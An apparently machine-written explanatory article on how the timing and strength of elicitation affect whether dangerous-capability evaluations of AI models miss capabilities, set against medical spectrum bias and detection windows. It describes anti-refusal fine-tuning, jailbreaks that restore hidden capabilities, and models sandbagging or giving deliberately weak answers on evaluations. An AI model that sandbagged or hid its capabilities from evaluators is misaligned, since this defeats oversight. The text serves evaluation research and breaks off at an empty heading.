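# How the timing of training and elicitation affects whether dangerous-capability evaluations miss capabilities

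## What the evaluations measure and when they can be run

The language model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, scores zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refuses to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further on biology, and its score rose above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

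A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something hazardous, such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Whether the model would do it for an ordinary user today is a separate question, and the two answers can differ widely, as they do for gpt-oss. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a constraint that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm.

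### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

Question sets are the cheapest and most common kind of evaluation. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and expert virologists average only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. Ho and Berg (2025) report this figure in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' biological tests. They argue that a high score on such a set is ambiguous, since real laboratory work is messier than any quiz, while a low score is a good sign. A low score is reassuring, though, only if the testers properly elicited the model's abilities.

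In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools and takes many steps on its own. The usual cybersecurity version is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a program to find a hidden string of text. Harder versions, called cyber ranges, emulate a whole network.

Uplift trials compare the work of people who use the model with that of a control group who don't. In Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition trial, as Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes it, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The effect a trial detects depends heavily on the task. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model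 had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A wet-lab trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found that access to a model had no significant effect on whether participants finished the multistage laboratory work.

Developers tie evaluation results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, a bug bounty and security against theft of the weights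 as safeguards for models that the company treats as CB-1. Test results can also inform the decision to publish a model's weights, which is irreversible once they are released, and OpenAI used its tests of gpt-oss in this way.

If an evaluation misses a capability, the developer may therefore release the model with too little protection. Developers sometimes guard against this by assuming a model has a capability unless they can show that it doesn't. In 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule the capability out. Ho and Berg think this decision was largely right, although the evidence was weak.

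### The stages of a model's life

A model goes through several versions before the public uses it, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Testers can evaluate any of these copies.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A checkpoint from this stage has not been trained to refuse, but it may not seriously attempt a task either. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, had to fine-tune their small pretrained models on example answers first, because otherwise the models often did not meaningfully try. A low score at this stage may therefore be weak evidence of what the model knows. Developers can also filter the pretraining data to keep a capability out, although the effect may be small. OpenAI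 filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without the same cut.

Instruction tuning comes next, usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. This training makes existing knowledge usable and adds skills, such as long chains of reasoning and using a browser or terminal. An evaluation run before this training will understate the finished model's capabilities for both reasons.

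A helpful-only model follows instructions but does not refuse harmful ones. Developers make it for testing, either by leaving out safety training or by reversing it afterwards. Wallace and colleagues reversed it with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and general benchmark performance held up. Some hazards can only be measured with a helpful-only model. Anthropic's finished Opus 5 refused to run a covert influence campaign, so the capability estimate came from the helpful-only version. Anthropic did the same two months later, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. However, a helpful-only model is trained differently from the product, and if developers branch it off early, it lacks whatever the later training added.

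Safety training mostly hides capabilities rather than removing them. Some techniques do aim to remove them, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which jailbreaks, prompts built to get around safeguards, restored the supposedly removed capabilities. How much is hidden varies by subject. Gpt-oss refused heavily on only one of the four in-house biology tests, the openly hazardous one, and never on the cybersecurity tests. Open refusals are easy to count, but a model can also give a deliberately weak answer. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for both by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts of its capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

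The release candidate is the version that the developer means to ship, and it may not be the most capable of the series. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an independent evaluation group, tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated biological tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

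Other evidence in the same assessment came from a single early snapshot. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 partly because the model got stuck checking its own work. Its example was a 24-hour protein-design project in which the older Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Two runs are very few, as Anthropic more or less concedes, and later training might fix this habit.

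Deployment both adds to a model's capabilities and hides some of them. Users bring tools, and a scaffold (software that gives the model memory and a working loop) can raise performance well above that of the bare model, but the developer's filters limit what users can get from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A tester who put hazardous biology questions to the public product would therefore be evaluating Opus 5 whenever the filters blocked a question.

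Finally, outsiders can make their own versions of a model. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing or train it further in a hazardous field, and "uncensored" copies of many open models are already public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that testing for an open release should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Outsiders could also modify a closed model in these ways if somebody stole its weights.

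### Counting right and wrong results

Medicine has a standard vocabulary for tests that miss things, and it starts from a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose that 100 models exist, that 20 of them truly have some hazardous capability, and that an evaluation gives these (invented) results:

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 12 true positives | 4 false positives |
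| Test negative | 8 false negatives | 76 true negatives |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the capability that test positive, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of cases without the capability that test negative, here 76 out of 80, or 95%. A false negative is a case that has the capability but tests negative. Eight of the 84 negative results, about one in ten, are false negatives.

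If the testers instead use safety-trained versions and 6 of the 12 detected models refuse, sensitivity drops to 30%, and 14 of at least 90 negative results are false. Specificity does not fall, because a refusal can only turn a positive result into a negative one, so a developer that tracked only false positives would not notice the problem.

Filling in the columns requires a reference standard to judge the test against, meaning the best available way to establish whether the condition is really present. A pathologist can often provide one with a biopsy. If an AI model completes a task, it can do the task, though the task may not represent the real world well. If it fails, the testers may not have brought out its best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no principled method exists to show that they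 did, so a score is only a lower bound on ability. As substitutes for a full reference standard, researchers compare a weak test with a stronger one on the same model, or plant a capability themselves so that they know it is there.

Evaluations also produce scores, so evaluators have to choose a cut-off. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. A slightly worse prompt could have put the first score below that threshold. Taking the best score from several snapshots, by contrast, raises sensitivity but loses some specificity, because one lucky run is enough for a positive result.

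### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Whether a language model has a capability is less clear than the table's division into present and absent suggests. Greenblatt and colleagues offer informal definitions and say they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it could not include a French-English dictionary. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if such a prompt exists but they don't know it.

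These definitions cover only capabilities that prompting can elicit, and explicitly exclude those that a model lacks under every reasonable prompt but that fine-tuning could easily bring out. A model might fail a test in March and pass it in April after training on a few hundred examples. If some prompt would have worked in March, the model already had the capability and the March result was a false negative. If no prompt would have worked, the March result was a true negative and the training created the capability. The scores are the same in both cases, and evaluators often cannot tell which one applies because nobody can try every prompt. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise in gpt-oss's biology scores partly to the end of refusals and partly to increased skill.

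The definition should probably depend on who might do the harm. Possession in this sense is about right for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts. It is too narrow once the weights are public, because an attacker can use a skill whether fine-tuning revealed it or created it. The test is then whether a given attacker could get the model to do the task with a given budget. Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker as a technically skilled group with computing time worth millions of dollars but no means of training such a model from scratch.

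Autonomous misbehaviour needs an even wider definition. Barnett and Thiergart observe that misuse is limited to the abilities people can elicit from a model, whereas a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator found. It might also sandbag (perform below its real ability on the evaluation).

### Levels of elicitation

Elicitation is the work of making a model show the best performance it is capable of; under-elicitation is a result below that because the testers did not bring the capability out. The methods run roughly from cheap to expensive:

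- **Plain prompting:** put the question to the model as written.
- **Prompt engineering:** add instructions, a role, worked examples or a jailbreak.
- **Repeated sampling:** take many attempts and keep the best answer or the most common one.
- **Tools and scaffolds:** supply a browser or terminal, and software that keeps the model working over many steps.
- **Anti-refusal training:** train the model to comply, or test a helpful-only version.
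- **Supervised fine-tuning:** train on example answers of good quality.
- **Reinforcement learning:** reward successful attempts, which requires a way to recognise success but no examples of it.

Evaluators who use a method lower on the list still need the ones above it. Fine-tuning does not show what a better scaffold would add, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, and reinforcement learning can fail because the model never produces a good answer for the reward to strengthen. Scaffolding alone can make a large difference. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw, and 71% in a single attempt after other researchers built a better scaffold around it.

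Which of the listed methods a tester can use depends on access. The last three need the weights, a fine-tuning service or the developer's cooperation, so an outside group that receives only the safety-trained model must rely on the first four. Developers also limit their use of expensive tests. Because Opus 5 did not appear to exceed Mythos 5, Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on it, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful help).

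## Spectrum bias and detection windows in medical testing

A sensitivity figure, such as the 60% in the invented table above, depends on which patients are tested, but medicine long treated it as a property of the test alone. Ledley and Lusted, whose work brought probabilistic reasoning into diagnosis, thought it depended on the test and the biology of the disease but not on which patients a doctor tested. In *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) explain that sensitivity is a share of cases, so a figure for it is incomplete unless it specifies the population they come from. In one study they cite, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a sensitivity of 64% in men and 30% in women, although the figure for women came from a sample of only 37.

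### Severity and the mix of cases

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) examined why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One cause was that studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test's sensitivity and specificity appear too high. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some cancers release into the blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a stain for white blood cells that doctors hoped would reveal bacterial infection.

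Suppose a test finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 80% of the cases in a sample are severe, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If only 20% are severe, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. The test's detection rate for each kind of case hasn't changed, but a family doctor who relied on the hospital's 88% would miss 33% of her cases when she expected to miss 12%. *Spectrum bias*, an article written from the general practitioner's perspective, likewise objects that studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, when a doctor usually needs the figure for a particular subgroup.

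Mild cases are harder to detect when a disease is defined by a threshold on a continuous trait that doctors can only measure with error. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases have no natural boundary and are defined this way. Diabetes, for instance, is defined as starting at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L (an invented figure). A person whose true value is 7.1 then has a 37% chance of a false negative, while a person at 8.0 has a chance of less than one in 2,000. The test's overall sensitivity therefore depends on what proportion of people with the disease are just above the threshold.

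Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with a threshold of 7 and shifted the whole population's values up or down. When average values were lower, fewer people had the disease and more of those who did were near the threshold, so sensitivity fell. Sensitivity varied by about 30% across the range they tried. They then simulated a population with two separate peaks, one for clearly healthy people and one for clearly ill people, with few people near the threshold. With 20% of people ill in both simulations, sensitivity was 85% in the single-peak population and 98% in the two-peak one. A test developed where a disease is common will usually have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

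Real data show this less consistently. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity only about a third of the time. But prevalence is a rough stand-in for severity, since a disease can be rare in a population yet advanced in the people who have it.

Mulherin and Miller, in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?* (2002), proposed the term "spectrum effect" for the variation in a test's accuracy between patient groups, and many later writers agree. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song note in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Spectrum bias is the error of applying that estimate to a different group.

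Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define bias more narrowly, using the term only if the variation also changes the test's likelihood ratios, which measure how much a result should change the odds that a patient has the disease. For a positive result, the ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). If one subgroup has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than another, the ratio can be the same in both, so that a positive result changes the odds by the same factor.

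The data come from 1,781 women who had both a cervical smear and the reference standard, an examination of the cervix with a biopsy of anything abnormal. The smear found 70% of women with lesions among those who came for routine screening and 93% among those referred after an earlier abnormal smear. Some of this gap arose because the pathologists knew the women's clinical histories. When they read the slides without that information, the smear found 75% in the screening group and 89% in the referral group, which narrowed the gap from 23 points to 14. Differences in lesion severity probably explain much of the rest. The smear found 95% of lesions in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer and marks the more serious lesions, and 64% in women who tested negative.

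Higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily make a negative result more reassuring. The test was more sensitive in the referral clinics, but 62% of the women there had lesions, compared with 5% at screening. Elie and Coste's figures imply that about 16% of negative smears in the clinics were false, against about 2% at screening.

### Comparing known patients with healthy controls

The cheapest way to study a test is to run it on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues call this a two-gate design in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2005), because the two groups enter the study by different criteria. In a single-gate study, everyone enters by the same criteria, such as arriving at a clinic with a certain symptom, and the researchers find out afterwards who had the disease.

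Two-gate studies tend to overstate a test's accuracy. Patients with an established diagnosis are often the most advanced cases, which raises sensitivity, and healthy volunteers rarely have the other conditions that cause false positives, which raises specificity. Doctors use tests on people whose status is unclear, and two-gate studies often leave those people out. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who most likely aren't, so the sample contains almost nobody in the first days of pregnancy, when the test is most likely to fail.

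They also work through an invented case in which a family doctor considers a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. A two-gate study used 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A study in the general population reported 72% and 92%. A patient with a positive result has a 78% chance of a bacterial infection on the first study's figures and a 50% chance on the second's. The relative difference is larger for negative results, of which 0.3% are false on the first study's figures and 3.3% on the second's.

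Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, measured the inflation across 184 real studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. Studies with a separate control group reported ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If specificity stayed at 90%, tripling the ratio would raise sensitivity from 80% to 92%.

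Lijmer and colleagues compared different studies, so other differences between the studies may account for some of this effect. Still, two-gate design had the largest effect of the flaws they examined. The second largest came from using one reference test to check positive results and another to check negative ones, which inflated the ratio by a factor of 2.2. Reading the reference test with knowledge of the result under study inflated it by a factor of only 1.3.

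Subtler forms of patient selection can also inflate accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues cite a later analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies that did not enrol patients consecutively overestimated accuracy by about 50%. Their example is ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found that scans by emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70%. Studies that did not enrol patients this way reported 100%, possibly because their researchers passed over complicated patients and unclear scans. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* collected the evidence on many such design features. It found that two-gate design and severity of disease had consistent effects, which were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

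Researchers can also narrow the range of cases after testing by dropping results they can't read. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of a scan for blocked heart arteries, where calcium deposits often make part of the image unreadable. When the analysts counted unreadable scans against the test (as false negatives in people with the disease and as false positives in people without it), accuracy was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other ways of handling them, such as leaving those patients out, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

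Rutjes and colleagues say that the restricted range of two-gate studies can be an advantage early on, presumably because a test that cannot separate the gravely ill from the healthy isn't worth developing further. A good result in such a study mostly justifies a better study. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, recommend a compromise that keeps costs down. They drew both cases and controls from 1,295 consecutive patients with a suspected clot, so the same entry criteria applied to everyone.

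### Measured effects of symptoms and dose

A meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for ruptured silicone breast implants found one of the largest effects on record. According to Pavlou and colleagues, accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without symptoms, and twice as high as in studies that included both. The measure of accuracy is probably the diagnostic odds ratio, since a percentage could hardly be 14 times higher. If so, and if specificity is 90% in both groups, a scan that detects 90% of ruptures in women with symptoms would detect only about 39% in women without them. Because this too is a comparison between separate studies, some of the factor of 14 may come from differences in scanners and readers.

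Good studies of breast implant rupture in women without symptoms are hard to run because the reference standard is surgery, and few women have an operation for an implant that gives them no trouble. Scaranelo, Marques and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the rupture of silicone breast implants*, avoided this problem by recruiting 44 women without symptoms who wanted their implants removed or replaced for cosmetic or psychological reasons.

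Policing offers a cleaner demonstration, because the researchers set the severity themselves. In the United States, specially trained officers examine drivers and judge whether they are under the influence of a drug. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the research that prosecutors use to show that the method works. In a 1985 laboratory study, healthy young men took known doses of known drugs before officers examined them. For every drug given at two doses, the officers were less accurate at spotting the men on the lower dose. The study's headline accuracies came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. The officers also knew beforehand which categories of drug to expect, so even the low-dose figures may overstate their accuracy.

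Sensitivity depended on the type of drug as well as the dose. A 1986 field study found sensitivities of 91% for phencyclidine (PCP), which has dramatic effects, and 19% for cocaine, and Kane considers both figures upper limits. The study's main result was that officers were right 94% of the time when they said a driver had taken drugs, but the way the sample was selected makes this almost meaningless. Other officers had already arrested everyone in the sample as visibly impaired, and 94% of them had drugs in their blood. Kane points out that officers would have been right equally often if they had tossed a coin to choose which drivers to identify as having taken drugs.

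### Detection windows

A woman in the first days of pregnancy is in one sense a mild case, but the same test that misses her pregnancy now will detect it within a week or two. Many other conditions are also present before a test can detect them, and some later become undetectable again. The detection window is the period when a test can detect a condition that is present.

The chance of detecting a coronavirus infection rises and then falls as the infection progresses. The standard test, PCR, copies any viral genetic material on a swab until there is enough to measure, so its result depends on how much virus is in the nose or throat that day. Kucirka and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known estimate of how the chance of a false negative changes by day. *Reconstructing the COVID-19 incidence in India using airport screening data in Japan* used their estimate and reports a sensitivity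 of 61.3% on the fifth day after exposure, when symptoms typically start, and a peak of 80.9% on the eighth. *Review of Current COVID-19 Diagnostics and Opportunities for Further Development* quotes a pooled analysis with matching results, in which the chance of a false negative was 100% on the first day after infection, 21% on the ninth and 66% on the twenty-first. Even on the best day, about one infected person in five tested negative.

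*Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* partly confirms this in a cohort of 60 people with symptoms, including three who never tested positive but later had antibodies, showing they had been infected. The estimated chance of a false negative was 34% on the day symptoms started and 11% four days later. These estimates are very uncertain, since the interval around the first runs from 21% to 51% and few people were tested before they felt ill. When the researchers counted from the last known exposure instead, the lowest rate was still above 40%. A likely reason is that many people had several exposures and were not infected by the last one. Errors in the starting date blur the curve by averaging days with low false-negative rates and days with high ones.

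Researchers can miss a detection window if they average over patients tested at different times. *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19* pooled 34 studies and estimated that a first test had a false-negative rate of 13%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 1.8% to 58%. It found no difference by how long patients had had symptoms. But only nine studies reported symptom duration, and only as a mean or median for all their patients, so the analysis could easily have missed a strong effect of timing within each study.

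Another difficulty is finding infected people who never test positive. Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR*, analysed patients who had several tests and at least one positive result. They found that the chance of a positive result fell with time since symptoms began, and that throat swabs did worse than swabs from deep in the nose. Their sample leaves out anyone who tested negative every time, which probably makes the test look better than it is. In the cohort of 60, such people made up 5%, and the researchers could count them only by using a second kind of test.

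HIV becomes detectable only some time after infection, and then stays detectable. The virus has to multiply before a test for its genetic material can find it, which takes roughly ten days to a month. Tests that look only for antibodies can't detect an infection until the immune system has responded, which may take three weeks to three months. Doctors call this gap the window period. A negative antibody test a week after a risky encounter is almost no evidence about that encounter, although it is good evidence about one a year earlier. The remedy is to test again after the window period, or to use a test that turns positive sooner.

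Cancer screening is meant to find tumours before they cause symptoms, so the useful detection window closes when symptoms appear. An interval cancer is one that surfaces after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The tumour may have been visible at the last screen and missed by the reader, or it may have been too small to see and then grown quickly. A better test or a second reader would help with the first kind, but only more frequent screening or a test that detects smaller tumours would help with the second. Radiologists re-examine the old images to try to tell which kind it was.

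### The interval between screens

How often must people be screened for a screen to fall within the window? Suppose that screens take place every *I* years, and that a tumour becomes detectable at a random moment between two of them. The wait until the next screen, *u*, is then equally likely to have any length from 0 to *I*. The screen comes in time only if the detectable phase, the period between the tumour's becoming detectable and its causing symptoms, lasts longer than *u*. If the lengths of these phases follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the probability of that is e^(−u/m). Averaging over all possible waits gives

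(1/*I*) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−u/m) du = (*m*/*I*)(1 − e^(−I/m)).

For a mean detectable phase of two years, the results are:

| Interval between screens | Chance that a screen falls within the detectable phase |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 88% |
| 1 year | 79% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 4 years | 43% |

Going from a screen every two years to one every year gains 16 points, and doubling the number of screens again gains only 10.

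If tumours are detectable for two years on average and the length of this phase follows an exponential distribution, annual screening misses a fifth of them, because 39% of the phases last less than a year. If every phase lasted exactly two years, a screen would always fall within it, even with screening only every two years. The mean alone is therefore not enough to choose an interval, and the formula's accuracy depends on the assumption about how the lengths vary.

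With annual screens, a tumour that is detectable for three months has a 25% chance of being screened in that time, while one that is detectable for a year or more is certain to be. Slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer, so the cancers that screening finds grow more slowly on average than those it misses. Epidemiologists call this length bias. It makes screening look more useful than it is, because patients with slow-growing cancers live longer anyway.

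The formula also assumes that the start of the detectable phase is independent of the screening schedule. If every tumour became detectable just after a screen, it would have to stay detectable for the whole interval to be caught, and the chance of catching it would drop to e^(−I/m), or 61% for annual screens and 37% for screens every two years. The assumption is reasonable for cancer screening because tumours don't start on a schedule.

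### Repeating a test

A test can miss a case even within the detection window. The obvious remedy is to test again. If each test has sensitivity *s*, the probability that *n* tests all miss a case is (1 − *s*)^*n*, so together they find 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* of cases. A test that finds 70% of cases would find 91% in two attempts and 97% in three.

This holds only if the misses are independent, meaning that a first miss does not make a second more likely. Barton and colleagues give an example, in another context, where independence fails completely. Suppose 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor in their blood, and a test detects the antibody perfectly. The test's sensitivity for the disease is 80%. According to the formula, testing each patient three times should find over 99% of patients, but it finds the same 80%, because the remaining patients have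 no antibody to detect.

Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes, and a mixture of severe and mild cases is enough to make the formula inaccurate. The test from earlier finds 95% of severe and 60% of mild cases, so its sensitivity is 67% in the sample where 20% are severe. The formula predicts that two tests will find 1 − 0.33² = 89% of cases. Even if misses are independent within each severity group, two tests find 99.75% of severe cases and 84% of mild ones, or 87% overall. The difference is small here, but the formula always overestimates. The cases the first test misses are disproportionately the difficult ones, so the second test has a lower sensitivity than the first.

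Whether repeating a coronavirus test helps depends on why the first one missed the infection. *Review of Current COVID-19 Diagnostics* attributes misses to too little virus at that stage of the infection, a badly taken swab, or a sample that degraded in transport. A second swab an hour later would probably correct for a poor sample, but a person infected yesterday would need another test on a later day. The review also mentions patients, mostly with stomach symptoms, whose throat swabs were negative while their stool samples were positive, so for some people a different kind of sample may help more than another swab.

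The cohort of 60 patients allows a rough check of whether repeated tests miss cases independently. The first test was positive for 43 patients, the second for another 12 and the third for two more, while three never tested positive. If everybody with a negative result had another test, one test found 72% of cases, two found 92% and three found 95%. If misses were independent, we would expect 92% after two tests and 98% after three, so the agreement is closer than one might expect. But the later tests also took place later in the illness, when sensitivity may have been higher, and this could have offset the difficulty of detecting the remaining cases. Only 17 people were left after the first test, which is too few to tell.

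Regular screening combines both problems. Let *p* be the probability from the interval formula, and *s* the probability that a screen within the detectable phase finds the tumour. If misses are independent, screening finds a share *ps* / (1 − (1 − *s*)e^(−I/m)) of tumours, because a missed tumour has probability e^(−I/m) of remaining symptom-free until the next screen. With a mean phase of two years, annual screens and *s* = 80%, the share is 72%. If the test always misses the same tumours, later screens find no more of them and the share is *ps*, or 63%.

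Repeating a test can greatly reduce specificity. If a single positive counts as a finding, only 86% of healthy people will test negative across three independent attempts with a test that has 95% specificity.

### What the study standards require

Two standards are meant to keep these errors out of medical research. QUADAS is a checklist for judging finished studies, and STARD lists what authors should report.

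The original QUADAS has 14 questions. The first is whether the patients in the study are representative of those who will receive the test in practice. The fourth is whether the time between the test and the reference standard was short enough to be reasonably sure that the condition did not change. Kane applied these questions to the three main police studies, and all three failed the first and passed the fourth.

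Its successor, QUADAS-2, groups the questions into four areas: patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and "flow and timing", which covers patient dropout and the delay between the test and the reference standard. Reviewers also judge separately whether the study applies to their own question, because a sound study of hospital patients may not apply to a screening programme with a different case mix.

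The acceptable delay depends on how fast the disease moves. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that a few days may be fine for a chronic disease but not for an acute one. Some studies use follow-up as the reference standard, waiting to see who falls ill, and that wait can be too short. They cite a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from seven months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. One likely reason is that patients who would develop the disease later still counted as healthy, so their normal scans didn't count as misses and their abnormal scans counted as false positives.

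A reference standard can also have its own detection window. An early study of chest scans for coronavirus used a single PCR test as the reference and calculated a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25% for the scans. Because PCR misses many early infections, some apparent false positives may have been infected people whom the scan correctly identified. Pavlou and colleagues list possible remedies, such as combining several tests into one reference standard or checking the result against what later happens to the patient.

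STARD deals with the same problems through disclosure. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe it as a standard under which researchers should report how severe the disease was among their participants and how much accuracy varied between subgroups. Under the current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), they should also report the time between the test and the reference standard and any treatment in between. With that information, a reader can reweight the results for a different mix of patients, as in the 88% and 67% example, if the study included enough mild cases to estimate the sensitivity for them.

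Many studies of medical tests still don't meet basic quality criteria. In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues found that only 15 of 218 test evaluations met all eight of their criteria. In a more recent meta-analysis, *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, 39% of 308 studies of tests for blood clots had a low risk of bias in every area. The risk of bias from flow and timing was high or unclear in more than a third of the studies.

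## Mathematical models of missed capabilities

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far testers' estimate of the danger falls behind the true level as AI systems improve. The model is comparable to those epidemiologists use to estimate how many tumours a screening schedule will miss.

### Danger on a single scale

Bova and colleagues place every AI system on one scale of danger, *y*. The testers cannot see the system's true level, *yₜ*, which rises over time. The tests lie along the same scale, from mild hazards to severe ones. The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level of danger that any test detects.

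The test-sensitivity rate, *r*(*y*), describes how well the tests cover each level of danger. It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can exceed 1, unlike sensitivity in the medical sense. At a rate of 2, the tests on a 0.1-unit stretch of the scale have about an 18% chance of detecting something there, provided the system really is that dangerous. Tests above the system's true level never detect anything.

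The estimate stays at or below a given level only if every test between that level and the true one misses. To find the probability of this, divide the stretch into short pieces of length *du*. The tests in each piece miss with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)*du*, and multiplying these probabilities together gives, in the limit,

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) *du*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *yₜ*.

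*F* is the probability that the estimate is no higher than *ŷ*. The integral is the total amount of testing between *ŷ* and the true value, and each additional unit of testing in that range divides the probability of a miss by about 2.7.

Three measures of performance follow from this formula:

- **Bias** is the average estimate minus the true level. Bova and colleagues call it positive, but their formula makes it negative, because the estimate can never exceed the truth. With a constant rate *k*, the average shortfall is (1 − e^(−k·yₜ))/*k*, which soon settles near 1/*k*.
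- **Detection likelihood** is the probability that the estimate has reached some danger threshold, given that the system has crossed it. It equals 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) *du*), with the integral running from the threshold to the true level.
- **Lag** is the average time between the crossing and its detection, leaving out crossings that the testers never detect.

### A worked example

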